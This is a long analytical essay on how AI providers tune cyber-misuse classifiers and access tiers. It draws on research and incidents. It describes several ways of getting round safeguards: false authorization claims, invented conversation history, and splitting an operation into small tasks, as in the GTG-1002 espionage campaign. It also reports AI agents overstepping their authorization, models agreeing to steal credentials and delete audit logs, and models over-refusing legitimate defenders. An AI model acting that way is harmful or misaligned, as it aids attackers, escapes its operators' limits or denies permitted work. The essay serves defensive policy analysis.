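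*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) discusses the same pattern in risk scores for courts and banks. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, holding everyone to the same level of risk generally produces different error rates. In the worked example, the provider blocks every user once the probability of harm passes 1 in 101, with or without a credential. If it used the public threshold for credential holders, it would block them at a probability of harm of about 1 in 3,000.

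I think this is a good answer to someone who objects to unequal error rates in themselves, but a weaker one to someone who worries about the harm from a single miss. Corbett-Davies and Goel list exceptions, including decision makers who are averse to risk and decisions that affect people outside the transaction. Both apply to security, because the victims of a miss are usually not the provider's customers, and an average over a million requests is not reassuring if one of the three misses shuts down a hospital.

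### When the rule gives the wrong threshold

The formula for the value of a claim assumes that context changes only the proportion of harmful requests, so within each class, the scores of holders and non-holders must have the same distribution. Elkan states this assumption explicitly, and Silva Filho and colleagues likewise limit their survey to changes in class proportions and misclassification costs.

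Security professionals probably violate this assumption, because their legitimate requests concern exploits and malware and so should score higher than other people's. Suppose their legitimate scores follow N(2,1) instead of N(0,1), while harmful scores stay at N(4,1). The threshold of 3.43 would then block 7.7% of their legitimate requests, about 250 times the 0.03% that the operator expected. The public threshold of 2.58 would block 28%.

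Recalculating the threshold with the correct distributions gives 5.85, at which the classifier misses 97% of harmful requests. The arithmetic is correct. Harmful requests are so rare here, and legitimate ones look so similar, that the classifier prevents hardly more harm than its false blocks cause. The policy with the lowest expected loss is close to switching the classifier off and relying on the credential. An operator who finds that conclusion alarming should check the assumed base rate and the assumed harm of a miss, and should consider a better classifier before looking for an intermediate threshold.

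Context can also change what a score means, and sometimes a simple shift corrects for this. COMPAS is a tool that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, and the two-point gap held across the range of scores. A system that treats a score of 7 the same for women and men overstates the risk for women.

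#### Unknown base rates

Operators often guess the base rate. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000 but the operator believes it is 1 in 10,000. In this example the threshold depends on the logarithm of the base rate, so the tenfold error raises it by only 0.58, to 3.15. That still increases the miss rate from 7.7% to about 20% and makes the total cost 62% higher than it should be.

Lecture notes from Purdue University on radar detection identify unknown costs and unknown base rates as the two basic problems with this method. The notes address unknown base rates with the minimax test, which uses the best threshold for the worst possible base rate. For the scores in the worked example, that threshold is about 1.03. It would miss only 0.15% of harmful requests but block 15% of legitimate ones, because it is the threshold for a population in which about a third of requests are harmful. A provider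 with honest customers would find this unusable. Provost and Fawcett suggest keeping the whole curve of possible error rates and choosing a point on it once conditions are clearer. This at least lets the operator correct a bad guess without building a new classifier.

Few studies have measured base rates in different contexts, but one experiment on agents shows how much they can differ. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, with 357 runs in total. They recorded whether its actions added up to a violation, such as reading confidential data and then emailing it out.

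| Task category | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 (3%) |
| System administration | 90 | 4 (4%) |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 (100%) |

One group of researchers concluded that a monitor calibrated for communication tasks would raise too many alarms in system administration, and that one calibrated for system administration would miss violations in communication. In a test set of 72 runs, their monitor, which uses separate probabilities for each category, caught 94.7% of the violating runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones.

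Most of that accuracy may come from the categories alone. A rule that flagged every run in the two riskier categories, whatever the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full data (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). Context therefore predicted violations well, but there is little evidence that watching the agent's actions added anything. The rates also don't describe ordinary use, because the experimenters designed the tasks with opportunities for violations and judged emails by the tool used, without checking whether the agent had removed the sensitive content.

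#### Tiers with more capability

An access tier may come with a stronger model or more tools as well as a higher threshold. The stronger model raises M, which pushes the threshold back down.

In the worked example, the credential makes harm thirty times less likely. If a miss in the verified tier also does thirty times as much damage, the two changes cancel and the threshold returns to 2.58. If a miss does a hundred times as much damage, the threshold falls to 2.27, and verified users should face a stricter classifier than the public. B may rise too, because a false block that delays an incident responder during a break-in does more harm than one that annoys a student. A higher B raises the threshold again.

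Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where the cost of an error depends on the individual case. Refusing a legitimate card payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. By these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%. A customer with an excellent record might therefore get more scrutiny on the large payment than a stranger would on the small one.

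### Capping the miss rate instead

An operator who can't put a number on M can cap the miss rate instead, much as Schwarz did in aiming to catch about 95% of harmful requests. In this method, called the Neyman–Pearson approach, the operator picks the more serious error, sets a limit for it, and makes the other error as rare as possible within that limit. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) adapts the approach to common classifiers and uses telling a cancer patient that she is healthy as its example of a serious error.

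*Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that the cost-based method requires known costs and does not hold either error rate below a stated level. A cap on an error rate can avoid both problems, but choosing the threshold takes care, because one whose error rate only just meets the cap on a sample will exceed it on new data about half the time.

With the scores in the worked example, a 5% cap on misses gives a threshold of 2.36 and a false block rate of 0.9%. The threshold is the same for strangers and credential holders as long as harmful requests have the same score distribution in both groups, because the miss rate depends only on those scores and not on the base rate. An operator who sets the same cap in every context has therefore decided that a verified user should get no extra permission for a clean record. Under such a cap, context moves the threshold only where harmful requests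 score differently, for instance because attackers with credentials word them more carefully.

The same 5% cap wrongly blocks more requests from legitimate users whose work looks dangerous. For the security professionals with scores of N(2,1), the false block rate is 36%. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) also notes that the uncapped error can become large, and proposes letting the classifier leave some cases undecided. For these professionals, a system could allow scores below 2.36, block scores above 3.64, and send the rest to a reviewer or a second classifier. It would then wrongly allow 5% of harmful requests and wrongly block 5% of legitimate ones without review, but 31% of all requests would need a second look. That much review may be practical for a company that sells to a few hundred vetted firms, but clearly not for a public chatbot.

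A cap on misses makes most sense where a single miss could be catastrophic and nobody can defend an estimate of the harm, as with biological weapons. For more ordinary cyber requests, where misses do serious but limited harm, weighing that harm against the harm from false alarms seems better to me, because a uniform cap discards most of the information the provider gets from verification. An operator can also combine the two by calculating the threshold from the estimated harms but never letting it rise so far that misses exceed a fixed limit.

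### Four ways to apply context

When a provider announces that verified users get fewer blocks, it may have changed any of four things.

The simplest method is to move the threshold without changing the classifier. *Safety Sentry* does this with a guard model that chooses between executing an agent's action, asking the user and refusing. If refusal is the most probable of the three outcomes, the system refuses at any threshold. Otherwise it divides the probability of executing by the combined probability of executing and asking, and compares the result with the threshold. With probabilities of 0.5 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.2 for refusing, the result is 0.625, so the system executes the action at a threshold of 0.5 but asks first at 0.7. A higher threshold is stricter here because the score measures safety, not harm. Moving the threshold cannot turn a refusal into permission, so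 the worst actions stay blocked in every deployment.

Shifting the threshold requires no retraining, and the operator can reverse it quickly. But the shift applies to everything the score measures. If one score covers all cyber misuse, raising the threshold so that a penetration tester can work also makes it easier for her to get help with ransomware.

Unblocking selected categories avoids this. For verified users, the provider might unblock exploit development but keep blocking ransomware. The formula supports treating categories differently because their base rates differ. If half of all requests for working ransomware are harmful, a credential that divides the odds by 30 lowers the probability of harm to about 3%, which is still above the 1% cut-off. For a category where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the probability is already below the cut-off. However, the classifier must be able to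 tell the categories apart, and a small change in wording can move a request on the boundary between two categories from fully blocked to fully allowed.

Using a different classifier or written policy goes further than moving the threshold, because it changes which requests score highly. It is the right remedy when no cut-off separates professionals' legitimate requests from attacks. Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate model to each category of task, and Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for men and women. The drawback is that data may be scarce. A classifier for verified penetration testers, for example, needs examples of harmful requests from verified penetration testers, and there will be very few of those if verification works.

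The last option is to give the user a different model. A provider can offer verified users a model with less training to refuse, since changing the classifier doesn't stop the model itself from declining. It can also send flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. A useful fallback lowers B, the harm from a false block, because the user still gets an answer, and this justifies a stricter threshold. If the fallback reduces B to a fifth and gives attackers nothing of value, the threshold for an unknown user in the worked example falls from 2.58 to 2.17. Misses drop from 7.7% to 3.4%, while the share of legitimate requests sent to the weaker model rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. But if the weaker model can't do a defender's work, the switch is as bad for her as a block, and a threshold based on the average user will be too strict for her.

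## Authorization claimed in the prompt

An operator can apply any of these policies only if it knows the context of a request. Often its only evidence is a sentence such as "the owner of this system has approved the test". Nobody has verified this claim, so its value as evidence depends on who could have written it and what consequences they would face if it were false.

### Who can write the claim

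The incident responder with the malware sample can state her authorization in the chat. If her employer has built its own tool on the model, the employer can state it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer sends with each user's messages. If she has an agent work through the case files, the statement may be in a document the agent reads, such as a letter from the owner of the infected machines.

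| Where the claim appears | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| User's message | Anyone who can use the application |
| Earlier replies in the conversation | Normally the model, but a developer who calls the model directly can supply invented replies |
| System prompt | The developer of the application, who may also be its only user |
| File, web page or tool result | Anyone who can edit the source, including strangers |

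Ordinary users of an application cannot change its system prompt, so the prompt looks more authoritative than a chat message. But a criminal who opens a developer account writes his own system prompt and can state in it that every user is a vetted analyst. The statement is good evidence only if the provider knows the developer and has reason to think the developer checks its users. The provider could then record that knowledge on the developer's account, and the statement in the prompt would add no further evidence.

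Text that an agent retrieves is even weaker evidence of authorization, because someone other than the responder or her employer may have written it. The malware's author can put a note in the file saying that it belongs to an approved exercise. Even a genuine letter from the owner proves little by itself, because an agent can't distinguish it from a forgery by reading it.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for penetration testing, includes the design rule that "a prompt is a request, not a control". A component in that project that wrote test attacks for authorized work began refusing tasks it had done a week earlier. Nobody had changed the project's code, but the model's provider had changed its classifier. The study recommends enforcing any property that matters in the software between the model and its tools, where wording has no effect.

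### Students who mentioned their role

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, measured how models responded to real defenders who mentioned what they were doing. It analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, and treated every prompt as legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. All three models were released in 2024.

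| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 12.2% |
| Without an authorization signal | 11.6% |
| With an authorization signal | 21.8% |
| The same tasks after removing the signal | 13.7% |
| With offensive terms but no authorization signal | 28.7% |
| With offensive terms and an authorization signal | 50.0% |

The models refused prompts that mentioned authorization nearly twice as often as prompts that did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that people attempting jailbreaks often claim to be security researchers.

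The effect may be real, but the study gives only a rough idea of its size. The researchers identified authorization signals by searching for keywords. Their list includes "authorized" and "blue team" (a team of defenders), but also "competition", "our network" and "pentest". Someone who writes "our network" has not claimed to have approval. Judging by the percentages, only about 100 to 150 of the 2,390 prompts contained a signal.

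The 50.0% figure is much weaker evidence. Campbell and colleagues don't give the number of prompts behind it, but their other percentages imply about ten, of which the models refused five. Five refusals in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 24% to 76%, which includes the 28.7% for prompts without the signal.

The refusal counts are too high as well, because the researchers detected refusals by matching phrases. In 200 responses that three of the researchers labelled by hand, the phrase matcher counted 50% as refusals and the researchers counted 35%. One of its phrases is a warning that something "could be used for" some purpose, so it can count a complete answer with a caution as a refusal. Answers about exploits probably contain more of these cautions than answers about log files, which would exaggerate the differences in the table.

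Students may also have mentioned the competition more often when they knew that a request sounded bad. The rewriting test addresses this by keeping the task and removing the signal, and the drop from 21.8% to 13.7% is the best evidence that the wording itself matters. But the comparison is imperfect, because the rewrite in the published example also changed the request's stated purpose. Llama refused a student's request for a program that tries default passwords on web applications "for a cybersecurity competition try-out". It then answered a version that said "cybersecurity challenge" and gave the purpose as improving the team's own skills instead of training others.

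Chance could also explain some of the drop. Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting prompts that a model had refused. A model's responses to the same prompt can vary, so some refused prompts would succeed on a second attempt without any rewriting. The researchers could have measured this by sending identical prompts twice as a control, but they don't report doing so.

Even if the effect is as large as it looks, the models may have been right to treat the claim as a warning sign. By the odds formula in the previous section, a claim should count against a user if attackers make it more often than legitimate users do. The competition data contain no attackers, so they show how the models' caution hindered defenders but not whether it stopped attackers. They also measure only refusals by the models, not blocks by a separate classifier.

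### Newer models

Later experiments confirm that unverified text can change a model's behavior, though they do not repeat the comparison. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 150 real questions from a public security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Three experts sorted the questions into benign, ambiguous and high-risk groups of 50. The researchers sent each ambiguous question on its own, then again after an invented conversation history in which the assistant had twice refused or twice answered the same question.

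| History before the question | Full answers to ambiguous questions |
|---|---|
| None | 301 of 400 (75.3%) |
| Two invented refusals | 231 of 400 (57.8%) |
| Two invented answers | 324 of 400 (81.0%) |

The invented history did not need to concern the same task. In a smaller test with 160 trials per condition, models gave full answers 42% of the time after invented refusals, 68% after invented answers to an unrelated request, and 77% after invented answers to the same request. A false precedent differs from a false claim of authorization, but someone with direct access to the model can easily write either. Yang and colleagues counted provider blocks separately from model refusals but treated both as failures to answer, so the totals measure what a user receives and don't isolate either mechanism.

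In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a user told Claude Code that he was a Wikipedia security engineer and asked it to test a login page on a Wikipedia address. The agent refused because it could not verify his job or Wikipedia's permission. Jones and colleagues consider the refusal correct because the imagined user was malicious, but they point out that the agent would also have refused a real Wikipedia engineer.

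In their main experiment, the web address in a request often affected refusals more than the system behind it did. The researchers served simple practice pages, built to be hacked, under the addresses of real organizations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all of these harmless exercises, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13%. When the researchers added vulnerable pages to real production websites, six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time. A model looked at the target, recognized a production system and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. The address is therefore another claim that a model may accept without checking, even when it could check.

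There is less evidence on claims in system prompts. Campbell and colleagues suspect that telling a defensive agent it is "authorized to analyze threats" would increase refusals, but they did not test it. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) reports 400 automated attacks on a practice server. In every run, the instructions described an authorized test, and no model kept refusing after a reminder. Neither Erdem nor Yang and Jones compared the same request with and without a statement of authorization, so their results can't show whether the pattern in the 2024 models persists.

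### The case for ignoring stated intent

If anyone can claim authorization and models react to the claim unpredictably, one solution is to leave it out of the decision. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), at the AI security company Irregular, develop this approach in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They asked experts to rate requests by their technical substance and disregard any purpose the user gave. The experts then searched for pairs of requests that got identical ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, and added or redefined rating dimensions until no obvious examples remained, ending with five dimensions.

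| Dimension | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack's total work the answer would do |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could cause if the user intended one |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer would demonstrate |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve the defences of the user or their organization |
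| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often legitimate users send requests like this |

If a user asks for a scan of a private program for common vulnerabilities, the experts rate the request's contribution to an attack as minimal, because the attacker would still have to do most of the work. If the user also asks for a working exploit, the rating rises to meaningful. If the user asks the model to find other systems with the flaw and attack them, the rating rises to full or nearly full automation. The experts can assign all three ratings without knowing who the user is.

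The framework can also distinguish requests that older attack classifications group together. Linder and colleagues compare two questions about making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco network device. Both fall under the same technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The experts rate the Windows request as low risk because administrators do this often, the technique is simple, and antivirus software would probably catch abuse. They rate the Cisco request as medium risk because it is rarer in legitimate work, takes more expertise and is harder to detect.

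A provider uses a decision tree to turn the ratings into a policy. The strictest of the three sample policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, and Linder and colleagues acknowledge that it would block many useful defensive requests. In the blocking rule from the previous section, contribution, risk and complexity help estimate M, the harm from a miss, and defensive benefit helps estimate B, the harm from a false block. To estimate the base rate, a provider would also need to know how often attackers send the same request. Linder and colleagues suggest adding this as a sixth dimension, since the ratio between malicious and legitimate frequency may matter more than legitimate frequency alone.

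Some researchers argue against using stated intent on the grounds that it is unreliable evidence and makes decisions inconsistent. They asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to hold passwords, download them and delete the audit logs. All three complied, but they refused when the same request came after an openly malicious introduction. An attacker can leave out the introduction, so a safeguard that depends on it gives little protection.

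The framework has not yet been tested on real traffic. Linder and colleagues labelled their examples by hand and report no miss rate or false block rate. They consider the frequency ratings highly subjective because experts base them on their own careers. Experts also disagreed about how much skill one standard password-extraction task requires. These disagreements would carry over to a classifier trained on such labels.

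### What content leaves undecided

If a hired tester and a thief ask for the same exploit, their requests get the same five ratings. Xiao's proof implies that a policy built on those ratings must allow both requests or refuse both.

Linder and colleagues object to basing a decision on an unverified statement, but they allow for verified context. As an extension, they propose access tiers ranging from basic registration to full identity checks, with more permissive policies for users who pass more checks.

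Jones and colleagues reach a similar position in a different way. They want agents to inspect the target before deciding whether to help. Under their proposal, agents should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power grid and transport systems, and always help with obvious practice targets. For everything else, which they say includes most current security work, the decision would depend on context. An agent could learn by inspection that a website belongs to a real shop, but not whether the shop hired the person asking.

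Ignoring every user statement also discards some useful evidence. The three models were wrong to help empty the cloud storage when the user gave no reason, but they were not wrong to refuse when the user announced a malicious purpose. Few legitimate users would describe themselves as thieves, so such an admission is rare but strong evidence of harm. A claim of permission is much weaker evidence because legitimate and malicious users both have a reason to make it. A policy can count admissions against the user while giving no credit for claims of permission.

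### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who falsely claimed to be authorized. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

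The attackers claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presented the work as defensive testing. The full report does not mention any claim that the targets had agreed to it. In a shorter summary, Anthropic wrote that the attackers told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. VentureBeat, citing a Wall Street Journal interview with Anthropic's Jacob Klein, reported that the attackers claimed to be conducting authorized penetration tests. The full report supports a false claim about employer and purpose, which is less specific than a false claim that the owner had consented.

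Besides claiming authorization, the attackers split the operation into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, each of which lacked the wider context. A request to check whether a password works looks ordinary if nothing reveals whose password it is. Anthropic published none of the conversations, so outsiders can't tell how much the story about a security firm and the splitting each contributed.

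Splitting a task into steps seems to help an attacker less when one system sees all the steps. When Yang and colleagues split tasks within a single conversation, where the model could see everything, the share of full answers fell from 74.2% to 57.2%. More than half of the responses that changed from an answer to a refusal referred to the earlier dialogue. The comparison is imperfect because the final message also had a different format, and even some benign requests lost their full answers.

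Anthropic says that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At its peak, the campaign produced several operations per second over thousands of requests, a rate no human tester could match. The operators could not disguise this behaviour as easily as they could lie about their employer. Anthropic then banned the accounts as it found them over about ten days, notified affected organizations and improved its cyber classifiers.

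### The Instagram account takeovers

The claim in the Instagram case was even simpler. People asked Meta's AI support assistant for help with accounts they didn't own, and it let them reset the passwords. These included the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* and other press reports from around the end of May 2026.

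Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, explains the failure. The assistant could send a password reset link to an email address that the user supplied. The system should have rejected the request if this address differed from the one on file for the account. Because of a bug in a separate piece of code, it did not compare the addresses properly and sent the link to the stranger. Meta maintains that the assistant itself worked as intended.

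The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. That figure is probably too high, since Meta's letter describes its Nebraska count as an upper bound that may include owners who reset their own passwords. Meta also states that the attackers could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* had reported that the method bypassed two-factor authentication. Meta's letter is the better source on how its system worked, although the company has an interest in making the breach look limited.

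The Decoder repeats a description of the incident as a "confused deputy" attack, in which a program uses privileges the user lacks on the user's behalf. This fits, since the assistant could trigger a reset that a stranger could not. The Decoder also describes the incident as prompt injection, in which a model mistakes hostile text for an instruction. That is less convincing if Meta's account is right. Asking a support assistant to reset a password is normal, and even a stricter model could not have determined which email address belonged to the account unless the software provided it.

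Meta's and Anthropic's systems both acted on false statements. Meta already had the data to catch the lie and needed only to compare two email addresses. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic had no record of which organizations had agreed to a security test, so it couldn't check the claim against its own data.

### Uses for an unverified claim

A provider can still use a declaration to make its system stricter. If a developer writes in the system prompt that an application only answers questions about electricity bills, requests for exploits are out of place, and the provider can lower the threshold for them. It doesn't need to check the statement, because an attacker gains nothing by lying to get stricter treatment.

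Statements about scope work in the same way. If a penetration tester writes that only two servers are part of the engagement, the system can block actions against any others, but it should not rely on the model to stay within the limit. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) describes tests of four models on 286 tasks with explicit limits on what the agent could do. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Ordinary pressures in the task caused more of these violations than malicious instructions planted in the material, so a limit written in the prompt can fail even when everyone involved is honest.

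Tightening the threshold in response to text in the prompt becomes risky when a third party can write that text. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, invented refusals reduced full answers by 17.5 percentage points, whereas invented acceptances added only 5.75. They did not test documents, but if documents have a similar effect, a malware writer could include text in a sample that makes the model refuse to analyse it, leaving the incident responder without the model's help. A sensible precaution is to let suspicious text in a file trigger a closer look, but not an automatic block.

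A claim can also help identify what to check. The provider can check "I own this account" against the email address on file, and "we were hired by this hospital" by contacting the hospital. If the provider cannot check a claim itself, it can direct the user to a verification programme and keep the ordinary threshold in the meantime. For agents, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* reports that asking the responsible person before completing a task can help the agent stay within its limits. The question must reach that person through a channel the requester does not control, because a malicious requester would falsely confirm that they have permission.

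Finally, a declaration creates a record that investigators can compare with later behaviour. If a user says he works for one small security firm but sends an agent against dozens of unrelated companies, the provider can question that specific discrepancy. The provider could also make a false statement grounds for closing the account, which would make lying slightly riskier. The record is only useful if honest users keep explaining themselves. If mentioning authorization makes refusals more likely, as it seems to have done with the 2024 models, defenders will learn to leave it out, and the claim will increasingly come from people who don't yet know that it backfires.

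## Authorization verified through an access programme

Anthropic and OpenAI both run cybersecurity access programmes, in which they check a person or organization in advance instead of relying on claims in the prompt. The incident responder with the malware sample could apply to either programme.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level until October 2026, when Anthropic replaced that level with three tiers. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains that approval under the single level lifted the blocks on high-risk dual use, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not on prohibited use, such as writing ransomware.

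| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, adversary emulation, offensive tools, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
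| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Defense Access explicitly covers the responder's job. It applies to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. It does not cover Fable, so a defender who is repeatedly blocked by Fable's classifiers has to switch models.

Some activity stays prohibited in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. Stating malicious intent therefore counts against a user even after vetting.

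The older programme's examples of prohibited use were techniques, whereas the new list consists mostly of effects and purposes. This suits red teams, who use criminals' techniques without wanting to cause damage. It also leaves some cases unclear, such as adversary emulation, which means copying the methods of a known attacker. Those methods often include evading antivirus software, and Anthropic's July policy for Fable 5 prohibited help with evasion for everyone. Red Team Access presumably allows some help with evasion, but how much is unclear from the published list.

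Approval covers cybersecurity only. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in every tier, so a hospital's vetted security team gets no extra help with virology. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is a separate scheme.

### What the evidence proves

If the responder applies as an individual, she needs a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. If her employer applies, an administrator submits one application with the company's legal name, address and registration number. Both applicants describe their security work.

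Red Team Access requires evidence of offensive work, which depends on the kind of applicant.

| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme, such as an ISO 27001 certificate; the team's name, lead and size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and certifications, published work or a redacted test report |
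| Security firm | One credential in the firm's own name, such as CREST accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities |
| Smaller firm without such a credential | Registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent redacted contract, report or client reference |
| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security programme |

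Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check at the source, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. By the odds formula, evidence is useful only if attackers rarely have it. An accreditation is strong evidence because an assessor has examined the firm. A CVE credit is weaker because skilled attackers find vulnerabilities too, although a firm that relies on one must also pass business verification.

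The checks establish who the applicant is and what work it does, but much less about any particular target. An in-house team that confirms someone approves each test is making a promise about future tests, and Anthropic can't tell from the application which systems the team will attack next month. The promise is still more credible than the same sentence in a prompt, because a named organization makes it and can lose its access by breaking it.

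Specialized Access comes closest to checking the target. It is for teams that attack systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test systems of this type and list what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most operators need help with defence and can get it from the lowest tier.

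#### Work for clients

Approval in any tier covers security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers independent bug bounty research, which means looking for flaws in another company's software under that company's rules, usually for a reward. It does not cover work for clients. A penetration testing firm that passes the Red Team review still may not use its access on a client's network. It needs a second approval for each service it sells, and it may give clients only finished work that its staff have reviewed.

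This restriction prevents clients whom Anthropic has never examined from getting the treatment it approved for the firm. When the tiers opened, Anthropic accepted applications only for services run by the firm's own staff. It now also accepts defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, but products that let customers write their own prompts remain ineligible.

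### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organizations. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds authorized attacks and controlled vulnerability research. For example, according to SiliconANGLE, finding out whether a newly discovered vulnerability can be exploited is a task for Red rather than Blue.

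The tier alone doesn't determine a user's treatment, because OpenAI sets the safeguards separately for each group of models. This is the position in November 2026:

| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
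| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

The exception is a Blue user whose organization also has Red approval, who can get reduced refusals on the three models in the second row. OpenAI's trust in the organization therefore benefits an employee to whom the organization gave only the lower tier.

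A responder with ordinary Blue approval has to choose between GPT-6.2 Sol with standard safeguards and the older GPT-6 Sol with reduced refusals. This fits the earlier argument that a miss on a stronger model can do more damage, so the same credential justifies less permission. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The restrictions may loosen, since OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users.

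### From approval to a single request

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how a company applies for access. The company fills in an intake form, and Persona, an identity verification firm, emails the company's contact to check the business. OpenAI then does its own review and decides which tiers the company may use.

At this point nothing has changed for the responder, because every Daybreak control starts switched off. For API access, an owner of the company's OpenAI organization has to enable Blue for a particular project, and the setting can take 15 minutes to apply. The responder's software must then use a key from that project. If she works in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and signs in with ChatGPT, an owner has to grant access to her role and she has to turn on a switch herself.

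The separate steps matter because one company can use OpenAI's models for very different purposes. A retailer's shopping assistant and security team might use the same account, for example. If approval applied to the whole account, the models would also refuse fewer requests from anonymous shoppers. OpenAI forbids using Daybreak for customer traffic and doesn't let anyone enable it on an organization's default project.

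In the last step, the responder's software sends the request, such as a question to GPT-6 Sol about how the malware sample hides from antivirus software. The request can include a field called `access_programs.cyber`, which OpenAI's *WebSocket events* defines as the cyber access programme to use for that request. The field accepts `standard`, `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. If the software leaves it out, the API selects a programme based on the model's cyber tier and the access that the organization and project have.

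| Project and model | Value of the field | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue enabled, GPT-6 Sol | `daybreak_blue` | Reduced refusals |
| Blue enabled, GPT-6 Sol | `standard` | Standard safeguards |
| Blue not enabled, GPT-6 Sol | `daybreak_blue` | Error 403 and no answer |
| Blue enabled, any model in the Blue cyber tier | Left out | Daybreak Blue |
| Blue not enabled, any model in the Blue cyber tier | Left out | Standard safeguards, or error 403 if the model requires Daybreak |
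| Red enabled, GPT-6.1 Terra | Left out | Standard safeguards |

The responder's question is worded the same in every row. A model in the Blue tier uses Blue whenever the project is authorized, so leaving the field out doesn't always mean standard safeguards. OpenAI's rule that approval alone changes nothing still holds, because someone must first enable the project. After that, a developer can receive Daybreak treatment without asking for it in each request. Terra is an exception and needs an explicit setting.

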